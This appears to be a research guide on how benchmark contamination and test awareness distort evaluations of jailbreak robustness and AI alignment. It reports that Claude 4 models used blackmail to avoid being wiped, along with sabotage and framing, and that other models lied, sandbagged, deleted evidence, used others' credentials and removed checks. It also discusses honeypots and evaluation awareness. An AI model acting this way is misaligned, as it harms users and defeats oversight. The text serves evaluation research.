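Researchers usually test chatbots and guardrails with published lists of harmful requests, because new lists take time to write and shared ones make results comparable. Two common lists, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, were released in 2024. An evaluator applies jailbreak methods to each request and counts how often the model complies. The people who train the models can also download these lists, so a safeguard that does well may have learned to refuse harmful requests in general, or only the listed requests and similar ones.

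### How harmful requests reach training data

Web scrapers can accidentally collect published harmful requests, as they do other public benchmarks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some base models, which have had only the first, broad stage of training, reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. It concludes that researchers can't assume a public base model is a clean starting point. But a scraped harmful request probably distorts a test less than a scraped exam question does, because the web page seldom includes the refusal that would count as the right answer.

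Developers deliberately train models to refuse harmful requests. This training requires examples of such requests, and public collections are the easiest source. Chua and colleagues, for example, trained HARC on harmful requests published with Circuit Breakers, and used 300 more from AdvBench, another public list, to locate the model's internal signals for harm and refusal. They tested it on JailbreakBench after checking for overlap.

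Some projects build safeguards from benchmark prompts. In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) built a safeguard that steers a reasoning model's activations away from unsafe content. They pooled seven public sources, including HarmBench and JailbreakBench, removed near-duplicates, and kept 2,000 prompts for testing and about 41,000 for diagnosing models and building the safeguard. They also tested it on prompts from four other public collections, which they call out-of-distribution. Those prompts were not used to build the safeguard, but the underlying reasoning model may have been trained on all eleven sources. Later tests of the safeguard on HarmBench will use a source that was also used to build it.

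Synthetic data make it harder to trace training examples back to a benchmark. A developer might ask a language model for twenty variations on each public request, add a refusal to each, and publish the results as a dataset. That dataset may contain no sentence from the original list, and another developer can train on it without knowing where the requests came from.

### Four checks for exposure

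Each check for exposure misses something, and *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) organises its taxonomy by the countermeasure that each kind of contamination defeats.

The simplest check is to search the training data for the test prompts. Exact matching finds only copies, so developers often measure the share of words that two prompts have in common:

overlap = number of words in both prompts / number of words in either

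If someone changes "front" to "back" in the request "Explain how to pick a neighbour's front door lock", the two versions share 8 of their 10 distinct words, an overlap of 80%. But the paraphrase "Describe ways to open the entrance of the house next door without a key" shares only "to", "a" and "door" with the original, which is 3 of 19 distinct words, or 16%. A search with a threshold low enough to catch this paraphrase would also flag many unrelated prompts.

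A developer can find many paraphrases of a benchmark prompt by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network produces to represent each prompt's meaning. The comparison also flags harmless questions on the same subject, such as how locksmiths train, so someone has to read the matches. It can't be expected to flag a new request of the same kind as the benchmark prompt.

Both searches require the training data. If a company keeps its data secret, outsiders can search only public datasets that it might have used, and a match there shows only that exposure was possible.

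The third check looks for unusual likelihood. A language model assigns a probability to each word given the words before it, so an evaluator can calculate how much a prompt of n words surprises the model:

average surprise = −(1/n) × [ln p(word 1) + … + ln p(word n)]

If a model assigns a higher probability to the published wording than to a careful paraphrase for 90 out of 100 requests, it may have been trained on the published wording. The originals may also just read more naturally, so the evaluator should repeat the comparison on a model trained before the list was published. Many commercial interfaces don't provide the probabilities needed for this test.

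This check can also miss safety training. In their ordinary refusal training, Chua and colleagues computed the loss only on the reply. A model trained this way learns to refuse a request without learning to predict its wording, and the refusal is usually a stock phrase, too common to identify the request. A normal likelihood is therefore weak evidence that a request was not used in safety training.

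The remaining check is to write fresh prompts and compare the model's results on them with its results on the public list. This requires only the model's replies, so it can be used even when the training data and output probabilities are secret. But a lower score on the fresh prompts may mean only that they are harder. The check would also fail to detect training on the public list if that training helped just as much with fresh prompts.

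### A guardrail that lost 57 points

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall score. It classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. The margin of error on the new prompts is about 8 percentage points, so chance can't explain the 57.2-point drop.

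However, the two sets have very different proportions of harmful and harmless prompts. The public set has 800 harmful prompts and 500 harmless conversations, while the new set has 135 harmful prompts and only 10 harmless ones. A guardrail that labelled everything safe would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, and exposure would play no part in that 31-point drop.

A fair comparison uses only the harmful prompts. Young reports each guardrail's accuracy on harmful prompts and on harmless prompts, but only for the two prompt sets combined. Accuracy on the harmful prompts in each set can still be estimated, but only as a range, because he does not report how many of the ten harmless new prompts each guardrail got right.

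| Guardrail | Accuracy, public / new | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught | Harmless prompts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% / 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% | 91.2% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% / 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% | 88.0% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% / 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% | 65.7% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% / 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% | 97.3% |

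LlamaGuard-3-8B's drop of 26 points almost disappears, because it came from the mixture. Qwen3Guard's remains between 53 and 62 points.

The new prompts also differ from the public ones in style. A typical public prompt openly asks for a script that hijacks computers. Young's prompts hide the purpose behind a plausible professional reason, as in "What security mechanisms protect against social engineering?" A guardrail that classifies this question as safe may have a different standard of harm rather than a weakness. Young acknowledges that he can't prove contamination and that a difference in style could explain the gap.

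The change in ranking is better evidence than the size of the drop. Qwen3Guard caught more of the harmful public prompts than Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B did, but fewer of the new ones. If the new prompts were just harder for every guardrail, Qwen3Guard should have stayed ahead. Its training evidently suited the public prompts better, perhaps because it included those prompts or just many others in the same open style.

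Young also ran Qwen3Guard with seven different instruction templates, and its accuracy varied by only 1 point. He takes this as a sign that the model understands harm. But the templates change only the instructions around each test prompt, so the stable accuracy is not evidence that the model hadn't seen the prompts in training.

He suggests that buyers who expect new attacks may do better with a guardrail that has a small gap, and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B has the smallest. But it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in either set and allowed only two thirds of the harmless ones. In 11% of cases it answered the prompt instead of giving a verdict. A guardrail that is equally poor on old and new prompts also has a small gap, so buyers should compare detection rates on new prompts and false alarms.

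### Newer chatbots on requests they had not seen

Young found a large drop on new prompts, but *SoK*, a survey of jailbreaks by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), found a small one. They used 13 attack methods to test whether two then-recent chatbots, OpenAI's o1-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, resisted jailbreaks better than older models because they had trained on HarmBench. They wrote new harmful requests and removed any that resembled HarmBench's in wording or meaning. To simulate exposure, they also trained two older models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on HarmBench itself.

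| Models | Attack success on HarmBench | Attack success on the new requests |
|---|---|---|
| Two older models | 60.0% | 58.7% |
| The same models after training on HarmBench | 32.1% | 32.6% |
| Two newer models | 19.8% | 22.8% |

Xu and colleagues report the newer models' advantage as 40.2% on HarmBench and 36.0% on the new requests. These figures are differences between attack success rates, so they are percentage points. The relative reductions in successful attacks are 67% and 61%.

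If the two sets are equally hard, the share of the HarmBench gain that does not appear on the new requests is:

(40.2 − 36.0) / 40.2 = 10%

Exposure probably explains more than a tenth of the newer models' gain, because this calculation detects only the part of its benefit that does not carry over to new requests. For the models trained on HarmBench, exposure caused the entire gain, but the same calculation gives (27.9 − 26.1) / 27.9, or 6%. Exposure would explain only a tenth of the newer models' gain, and better safety methods the rest, if none of the benefit of exposure carried over, but this experiment suggests that most of it does.

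Training older models on HarmBench reproduced 69% of the newer models' advantage on HarmBench and 73% of their advantage on the new requests. Xu and colleagues nevertheless attribute the advantage mainly to better data, alignment training and testing by attackers. They may be right, since their experiment shows how much exposure to the benchmark could improve results, but not whether o1-mini or Claude was exposed. The newer models' remaining 12-point lead on HarmBench over the retrained older models better supports their view. Xu and colleagues do not say whether the retrained models also began refusing harmless requests.

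The published results also appear to contain a mistake, because the 13 figures for the trained Mistral on HarmBench are identical to those for the trained Qwen on the new requests. If the Qwen figures are wrong, only Mistral has usable results on both sets, and its attack success fell by 35 points on HarmBench and 18 on the new requests. If the Mistral figures are wrong, only Qwen has usable results on both, and its attack success fell by 20 points on HarmBench and 34 on the new requests. In either case, at least half of the gain carried over to the new requests, but the close match between 27.9 and 26.1 may be a coincidence.

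The 36-point advantage on new requests is useful to a company choosing a chatbot, whatever caused it. But the 13 attack methods were already public, so developers could have trained against them. One method, LLM-Adaptive, succeeded on more than 90% of HarmBench requests against both older models and on none against the newer two. Another, ReNeLLM, still succeeded on 69% against o1-mini and 80% against Claude. We would expect such uneven results if developers had prepared for particular attacks, though other safeguards could also produce them.

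### Checking that the new requests are equally hard

The 10% figure also depends on HarmBench and the new requests being equally hard to resist. If the new requests are harder, a model that was never trained on HarmBench will also do worse on them, and an evaluator may mistake the difference for an effect of exposure. Easier requests can hide a real effect. An evaluator can check whether the two sets are equally hard by running both on a model that can't have been trained on HarmBench.

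Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 is suitable because its makers published its weights in 2023, before HarmBench existed, and those weights can't have changed since. GPT-3.5-Turbo also dates from 2023, but OpenAI could have updated the model behind its interface. Xu and colleagues describe Qwen2.5-7B as older than HarmBench too, but the technical report they cite for it is from December 2024, so the model may well have been exposed to the benchmark.

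They ran nine models on both sets. Averaging their results over the 13 attacks gives these figures for six of them:

| Model | Attack success on HarmBench | Attack success on the new requests | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 59.2% | 46.3% | −12.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.1% | 59.2% | −2.9 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 61.6% | 60.6% | −1.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23.2% | 21.7% | −1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 35.1% | 43.2% | +8.1 |
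| o1-mini | 16.8% | 26.2% | +9.4 |

The new requests were, if anything, easier for the two models from 2023 to resist. An evaluator can adjust for this difference in difficulty by subtracting the unexposed model's change from the tested model's. With Mistral as the reference, o1-mini did 9.4 − (−2.9) = 12.3 points worse on the new requests after this adjustment, and Claude did 1.4 points worse. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the reference, the figures are 22.3 and 11.4. Since the results differ by 10 points depending on the reference, one unexposed model is not enough to adjust for difficulty.

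Nearly all the success rates on the new requests are multiples of 2%, which suggests that there were only about 50 requests, compared with HarmBench's 200. Differences of a few points may therefore be due to chance. The reference models should also have roughly the same success rate as the tested model, because the same change in difficulty can shift a 60% success rate by more points than a 17% one.

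Qwen2.5-Max did worse on average on the new requests entirely because of two attacks, LLM-Adaptive and ReNeLLM. They never succeeded against it on HarmBench, but succeeded on 74% and 66% of the new requests, respectively. The model may have learned to recognise HarmBench requests even when these attacks disguise them. But a filter or a technical fault during the HarmBench run could also have produced the two zero scores, so an evaluator should repeat the run before drawing conclusions about the model's exposure to HarmBench.

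The survey also gives two versions of the results on the new requests, which differ for three of the four models in the comparison that produced the 36.0 figure. With the averages in the table above, the newer models' advantage on the new requests is 31.6 points instead of 36.0, and the apparent share due to exposure rises from a tenth to about a fifth.

An evaluator writing a new set can avoid some of these problems. For each old request, she can write a new one about the same type of harm, with similar length and openness, and apply the same attack to both. She should keep the proportion of harmless prompts the same, and have people judge whether a model should refuse each prompt without knowing which set it came from. She can then run the pairs on several old models with published weights and rewrite the new requests until both sets are about equally hard for these models. She should finish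 this before running the model she wants to test, because otherwise she might adjust the set until it gives the result she expects.

### Giving every model the same training

Another solution is to equalise models' exposure instead of trying to detect it. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, point out that models differ in how much they have practised the type of task in a benchmark, even if none has seen the test items. They propose giving every model the same ample training on the task before comparing them. When they did this for tests of knowledge and arithmetic, newer models lost much of their advantage over older ones.

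For a safety test, the evaluator would train every model on the same harmful requests paired with refusals and the same harmless requests paired with proper answers, then test them all on other requests. Suppose jailbreaks succeed 20% of the time against one model and 35% against another before this training, and 11% against both afterward. The first model's lead probably came from preparation that the second could easily be given. If the rates after training were instead 8% and 22%, the first model would have some advantage that this training doesn't supply. The training must continue until more of it helps neither model, because otherwise a model that had more practice beforehand keeps its head start.

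This suits a developer choosing a base model or comparing training methods. Chua and colleagues did something similar when they applied HARC and ordinary refusal training to the same starting model with the same data, so that the difference in results came from the method. Their comparison with DPO is less controlled because DPO used a different public dataset.

Extra training on the benchmark doesn't suit a company that wants to know how safe a finished chatbot is. It produces a different model from the one customers will use, and may weaken the original's safeguards. It also requires permission to train the model, which Xu and colleagues did not have for o1-mini or Claude. They could give the older models extra practice on HarmBench but not the newer ones, so they adjusted only one side of the comparison. For a finished chatbot, the evaluator has to rely on fresh requests, and should publish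 the chatbot's results next to those of the unexposed reference models.

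## Testing alignment after training on similar scenarios

Developers usually test alignment with honeypot scenarios, which tempt a model to misbehave when nobody seems to be watching. Anthropic has also trained some of its models on such scenarios. Using new wording helps less in a test of alignment than in a test of refusals, because a model that recognizes a staged situation may behave well in it and differently elsewhere.

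### Why Claude 4 resorted to blackmail

In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which models from several companies sometimes did serious harm to protect themselves or their goals. All the people in the test scenarios are fictional. In one scenario, a model with the goal of serving American interests works through a company's email. It learns that the company is about to wipe it and that Kyle, who is in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. The model can threaten to expose the affair unless Kyle cancels the wipe, or it can accept the company's decision. Other scenarios offer a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

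In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models behaved this way and tested ways to stop it. They considered three explanations: the safety training might have rewarded the behaviour by accident, training for other skills might have produced it as a side effect, or the safety training might have had a gap. They think the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of the safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools, such as an email account. When a scenario did provide tools, the model seems to have treated it as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs do in science fiction. In a research-sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

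### From 22% to 1%

Kutasov and colleagues first tried training on scenarios very similar to the test. They used Claude to generate tens of thousands of situations in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They collected responses, kept about 10,000 in which the AI behaved well, and trained Sonnet 4 on them. Sonnet 4's pretraining had ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the published scenario could not have been in its pretraining data. The training lowered the average rate of misaligned actions across the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests only from 22% to 15%.

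They then improved the responses by adding instructions to the prompt during generation, such as to acknowledge uncertainty and to work openly within established rules. They removed the instructions before training, so the model learned to respond that way unprompted. The AI declines to misbehave in both sets of data, but its explanations differ. In one original response, an AI that assesses damaged boats devotes most of its analysis to its goals and only a sentence to rejecting the idea of sabotaging a rival system. In one improved response, an AI notes that changing its performance data would be falsification, agrees that the company is judging it by an unfair measure, and decides to say so through proper channels.

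The table gives the results for Sonnet 4. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Training data | Size | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Honeypots with plain good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Honeypots with ethical reasoning in the responses | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
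| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit, in which one AI model plays out a wide range of situations with the model being tested and another scores the tested model's behaviour. Training on honeypots did not reduce misalignment on these held-out measures, although it had nearly solved the problem as judged by the earlier tests. They call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. This is close to what MacDermott predicted for a test that developers train on.

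### Advice to users

In the last row of the table, the user faces the dilemma. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants automated defences to act more often without human approval, because attacks now move faster than his analysts. The assistant suggests faster approval procedures and a tiered system, but declines to pick a threshold and leaves the decision to the people responsible for the grid. The assistant has no tools and nothing of its own at stake, so the situation is very different from the blackmail scenario.

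Training on the advice data worked as well as training on the best honeypot data, and used about 1/28 as much text. The model trained on the advice data also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour in an older version of the audit. This is good evidence that a developer can improve behaviour in a test without training on anything that looks like the test.

The result is weaker evidence that advice is a better subject for training than honeypots, because the responses also differed in quality. After drafting each piece of advice, Claude rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave. Kutasov and colleagues do not describe rewriting the honeypot responses this way. When they left the rewriting step out of the advice data, the rate of misaligned actions was 19%, barely below that of the original model. Training on honeypot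 responses that had been rewritten as carefully might have required far fewer than 85 million tokens.

The honeypot tests were also not fully independent of the advice data. Kutasov and colleagues compared many versions of their datasets, and they generated the advice prompts from a summary of the behaviour they wanted to prevent. No test scenario entered the training, but the tests probably influenced the choice of data, so the 1% result may be slightly too favourable. The audit is better evidence because it covers many situations unrelated to blackmail or sabotage.

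Training on documents also helped. Kutasov and colleagues generated articles, podcast transcripts and other texts about the constitution, along with stories in which an AI behaves well. None was written with the honeypots in mind, and many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations. In a model with little other safety training, training on a large set of these documents lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. But the model gave different answers when asked what Claude believed and what it believed itself, which suggests that it had not fully adopted the character in the documents.

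Kutasov and colleagues made a small change to the safety exercises, conversations where a user makes a harmful request. They added descriptions of tools that were no use for the request and varied the instructions that came before it. The model's behaviour in the honeypots then improved faster during training, although the exercises still didn't require it to act on its own.

### Narrow faults and symptoms

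Kutasov and colleagues consider training on test-like data sensible for a narrow fault, such as a weakness to one particular jailbreak. But a model that blackmails Kyle probably has a broader fault, and blackmail is only one symptom of it. Training on similar scenarios may stop the blackmail without fixing the broader fault.

A developer who can't tell whether training fixes the cause of a failure or only a symptom can train a disposable copy of the model to avoid the failure, then test it in situations that look different but share the suspected cause. If the model blackmails people because it is generally willing to break rules for a goal, training it not to blackmail should also make it less likely to falsify accounts. If it blackmails less but falsifies accounts as often as before, the training fixed only a symptom.

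Kutasov and colleagues mostly used small and medium-sized models in their experiments, and they have no systematic evidence on how the methods work at larger scale. Their tests cover three types of honeypot, and their audit covers a broader but finite set of faults. They don't fully understand why documents teach the constitution better than conversations do. They also don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training rewarded cheating. Claude Opus 4.5 took no misaligned actions in the honeypot tests, but Kutasov and colleagues warn that this does not guarantee safe behaviour elsewhere.

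### What happened in the released models

Anthropic used the synthetic honeypots to train only two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaves much more often than Opus 4.5 or either Claude 4.6 model, which Anthropic trained without the honeypots.

Sonnet 4.5 also often remarked that it was being tested. Anthropic found such remarks, or refusals on similar grounds, in about 13% of its automated audit transcripts. The UK's AI Security Institute found them in 16.6% of its own scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. But Sonnet 4.5 did no better than earlier models when the institute asked it directly to distinguish test situations from real ones. It may therefore have been more likely to mention its suspicions without being better at recognising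 tests.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Sonnet 4.5 referred unambiguously to testing in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. Sonnet 4.5 never used strategic deception in Apollo's tests, while the comparison models did in up to 12% of cases on some tasks. In at least some situations, Sonnet 4.5 was more likely to be honest when its reasoning mentioned a test, so Apollo could not rule out that awareness of being tested explained part of the lack of deception.

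On a set of 100 synthetic honeypots, Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned actions, while Sonnet 4 took them in about 11%. But Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested more than 80% of the time, which leaves fewer than 20 responses that didn't mention it. A model that misbehaves 11% of the time has about a 10% chance of behaving well in all 20 of 20 scenarios (0.89²⁰). The responses that don't mention a test are therefore only modest evidence that Sonnet 4.5 behaves better than Sonnet 4 when it suspects nothing. A model can also suspect a test without mentioning it.

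Anthropic suspected that the model's awareness of being tested came from training on situations broadly similar to the tests. During training, the model had remarked, for example, that it was being tested on whether it would falsify financial documents. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic therefore removed the honeypots and other training material that it thought might be responsible. It instead used requests for advice in which an unethical shortcut would solve the user's problem. An early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned tests less often than Sonnet 4.5 did, but the remarks became more common during training and ended at a similar level.

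So honeypot training can't be the only cause of evaluation awareness. Anthropic's best guess is that Opus 4.5 also learned in training to think about the motives behind a user's request, which can include testing the model. If so, some of the careful reasoning developers want may make models suspect they are being tested. But the two models differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't show how much honeypot training contributes. Measuring that would require two models that are identical except that only one was trained with honeypots.

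Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested, and that its internal activations largely distinguished tests from real use. Anthropic has so far found only modest effects on the model's behaviour.

### Suppressing the signs of awareness

To find out whether awareness of tests makes a model behave better, researchers can try to suppress that awareness. Anthropic recorded Sonnet 4.5's activations on a sentence about an AI being tested and on a similar sentence about an AI talking with a user. The difference between the two sets gives a direction that should represent testing. Anthropic then pushed the activations in the opposite direction while the model worked through a scenario. It did this with 14 directions, some from pairs of sentences like these and others from patterns associated with fiction, fakery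 or simulation.

| Scenarios | Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test | Misaligned actions, unchanged | Misaligned actions, strongest effect of suppression | Misaligned actions, Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | A few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not reported |

Any large enough disturbance might make a model behave badly, so Anthropic also pushed the activations in ten random directions with comparable strength. On the synthetic honeypots, these random pushes reduced mentions of testing by less than the original intervention did, and they produced no misaligned actions. The 8–9% figure is therefore unlikely to come from disturbance alone, although it is the largest of 14 results and most of the others were between 0% and 5%.

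In one scenario, the model could delete files that showed its own misconduct while the company's logging was off. The unmodified Sonnet 4.5 refused and said it would be open about the situation, without mentioning a test. After Anthropic suppressed the activation direction associated with testing, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files. The unmodified model may therefore have suspected a test without saying so. But the modified model deleted the files without the reasoning that normally accompanies misbehaviour in these scenarios, so the suppression may have impaired its judgement instead. The direction might also combine awareness of testing with good conduct, in which case suppressing it would weaken both.

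Anthropic got larger effects with an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5. Under suppression, that version sometimes misbehaved more than Sonnet 4, which the final version never did. Anthropic takes this as a sign that later training improved the model's behaviour in ways that don't depend on awareness. Alternatively, awareness may have become harder to remove. Nearly every direction reduced the earlier version's mentions of testing to zero, while in the final version suppression reduced them but often left some.

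The results for Opus 4.5 are harder to interpret. In the automated audits, suppressing awareness modestly increased misaligned behaviour, but random directions had a similar, though weaker, effect. In the honeypot tests, suppression made no difference to research sabotage or framing, but it slightly increased blackmail, which random directions did not. In tests of deception and flattery, some awareness directions made the model behave better, and random directions sometimes changed the scores by as much.

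Anthropic concludes that awareness of being tested influences Opus 4.5 less than Sonnet 4.5, but it used somewhat different directions and tests for the two models. It no longer relies on the honeypot tests as its main evidence about this kind of misbehaviour, because they produce so much awareness. The Sonnet 4.5 experiments give fairly good evidence that awareness contributed to good behaviour in some scenarios. They can't show how the model would behave if it didn't suspect a test, because nobody knows how much awareness each direction removed.

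### Training against scheming

OpenAI and Apollo had a similar problem in 2025, although they tested on situations well outside the training data. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that they trained two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, against scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. Since these models could not yet carry out elaborate schemes, the researchers measured covert actions such as lying, withholding information and deliberately doing badly on a test.

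The researchers trained the models to reason from written rules, including one against covert actions and one that required openness. They also included ordinary requests that the models should fulfil, to keep them from learning to refuse too much. They then tested the models on 26 types of test with more than 180 environments. Covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

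The tests were unlike the training, so the improvement would be strong evidence of better behaviour if awareness of being tested played no part. But the training also made the models mention tests more explicitly. The researchers edited the models' written reasoning to see whether this mattered. Covert actions increased when they removed statements about being tested and decreased when they added them. Because the researchers changed the statements themselves, this is more direct evidence than a correlation between such statements and good behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore depend on recognising a test, but the experiment doesn't measure how much would remain in real use.

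A test can therefore be only partly held out. Even if its situations are new to the model, the model can still recognise them as tests if they all look staged. To rule this out, a developer has to vary how artificial the scenarios look as well as what they are about.

The effects of later training are also uncertain. When the researchers trained a safety-trained model further for performance alone, its covert actions increased again. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements lasted through later training, but their later training was for harmlessness. The two results are compatible, and they suggest that developers should repeat the alignment tests after the last stage of training, whatever its purpose.

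### Worse behaviour under test

On 3 November 2026, OpenAI published a comparison of how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, its programming tool. According to Infobae, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found that all six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. This result runs against the natural assumption that a model behaves better when it recognises a test.

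The models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. What they thought the test was for made a large difference:

| What the model thought the test measured | Respected the warning |
|---|---|
| Whether it respects warnings | 61.3% |
| Whether it resists planted instructions | 22.8% |
| All test cases | 46.1% |

A model that expects planted instructions may mistake a genuine warning for an attempt to distract it from the user's task, and ignore the warning to pass the test. Training against prompt injection may have had a related effect on Opus 4.5, which left out suspicious material the user needed to know about.

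The guess may not explain all of the difference between 61.3% and 22.8%. Some warnings may have been so unclear that the models were more likely both to misunderstand the test and to ignore the warning. Hsu and Arnesen also say that their test cases and real cases match only approximately, and six models are too few for a general rule. But the result shows that awareness can bias a safety test in either direction, so an evaluator can't correct for it by assuming that the true rate of misbehaviour is always higher than the measured one.

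OpenAI says in *How we measure alignment*, a post of 3 December 2026, that models which did better in the test also tended to do better in real use. A developer could therefore use such a test to choose the better of two models even if its percentages are wrong, provided she has trained neither on it.

OpenAI combines three kinds of evidence. It runs fixed tests of known faults, which make successive models easy to compare. It monitors models during training and internal use, where the tasks are real, but rare faults may take a long time to appear. It also uses AI agents as auditors, which search for misbehaviour by repeatedly changing a task and watching the response. These auditors have found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked them and made up records to replace lost ones. Since auditors look for the conditions that make a model fail, their findings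 show what it can do wrong but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

Another method is to take a real conversation, remove identifying details and let a new model continue from the same point. If the task needs tools, a second model simulates their replies, using a copy of the original files and records of the tools' earlier outputs. The new model has fewer artificial details to notice than it would in an invented scenario. But a simulated tool can give inconsistent replies, and OpenAI expects later models to become better at noticing them.

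There is some evidence that realistic tests are also better to learn from. In a separate post on models that work for long periods, OpenAI says it paused internal use of a new model after several incidents and built tests from the observed failures. Improving the model's results on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. The real tasks presumably resembled the incidents, so the improvement carried over to similar work, but we don't know whether it extends to unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

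### Telling better behaviour from recognition

An evaluator can start by building two versions of each scenario. One is an ordinary honeypot, with a convenient temptation and a suspicious lack of oversight. The other puts the same choice into records of real work. She runs both on the model before and after training. Suppose these are the rates of misbehaviour (the numbers are invented):

| Model | Obvious test | Realistic version |
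|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 22% |
| After training | 1% | 12% |

The rate falls by 19 points in the obvious test and by 10 in the realistic version. The 10-point fall is the better estimate of how much behaviour has improved in real work. The other 9 points may come from the model recognising the test, or from the realistic version looking less like the training data.

To separate these explanations, she can add a sign of testing, such as a folder with "evaluation" in its name, to the realistic version without changing the choice. If misbehaviour falls from 12% to 4%, the trained model behaves better when there are signs of a test. She should try the same change on the original model. If its rate falls as much, the training did not create the sensitivity to those signs. She should also check that the model noticed the folder, because a sign it overlooked can't affect its behaviour.

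Counting how often a model mentions being tested is a useful but incomplete measure of its awareness. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic considers its measures of awareness imperfect and thinks models may recognise more tests than researchers think. An evaluator should therefore not assume that a model suspected nothing just because it did not mention a test. When the model's reasoning mentions a test, she should record what the model thinks the test measures. If most failures come from wrong guesses about this, she should make the scenario clearer before concluding that the model is unsafe.

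If she has access to the activations, she can also try to suppress the model's awareness of being tested. She should compare the result with several random directions of the same strength, and check that the model can still do ordinary tasks under the same disturbance. If misbehaviour increases, and no random direction produces the same increase, that is evidence that the model was behaving better because it was aware of being tested. If nothing changes, the model may behave well for other reasons, or the method may not have fully suppressed the model's awareness.

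The most direct check is to compare the test with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. Outsiders can rarely do this because companies usually can't share private conversations with them, as OpenAI acknowledges. An outside evaluator can ask the company to run the comparison and publish the number of cases, how it matched them and how often the model mentioned a test in each setting. Without that information, a company that has trained its model on honeypots can fairly claim that the model now behaves well in them, but it needs other evidence for any claim about how the model behaves in real use.

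## Keeping a test set held out and reporting the result

A developer who wants a trustworthy robustness figure at the end of a project has to protect the test from the start, because she can't make a model forget what it has trained on. She needs a sealed test set, a held-out test that she keeps from the people and systems that train the model and uses only a few times.

### Dividing the tests before training

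A researcher should first sort her attacks by mechanism and assign each mechanism to only one set. For a chatbot, she might use stories, false identities and forged system messages for training, long conversations for the development test, and ciphers for the final test. If she split the attacks at random, every mechanism would appear in all three sets, and the final test would contain no new ones.

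Different people should write the training attacks and the sealed set, using different generators. A language model that writes both may reuse phrases and plots, which the chatbot can learn to recognise. Those writing the sealed set need to know the threat model and the forbidden subjects but shouldn't see the training attacks. Someone who works on neither set can compare the two and remove any overlap.

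The developer should also fix the pass mark, the attack budget and the maximum number of times the sealed test set can be used before training begins. The set's custodian can test the original model on it at the same stage and withhold the result until the end, so that the training team learns nothing from the comparison during training.

### How choosing the best score inflates it

Suppose a developer scores 50 versions of a model on 400 items, and each version has a true accuracy of 90%. The typical chance error in one score is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400), or 1.5 percentage points. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of the 50 scores exceeds the true accuracy by 2.25 times the typical error on average, or about 3.4 points. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

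| Equally good versions compared | Average inflation, 400 items | Average inflation, 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 10 | 2.3 points | 0.5 points |
| 50 | 3.4 points | 0.7 points |
| 1,000 | 4.9 points | 1.0 point |

In practice, versions of one model tend to get the same items wrong, so they share much of the chance error in their scores, and the shared part favours none of them. If the correlation between their scores is 0.75, the inflation with 50 versions and 400 items falls by half, to 1.7 points. The developer can avoid this inflation by choosing a version on the development test and scoring only that version on the sealed set.

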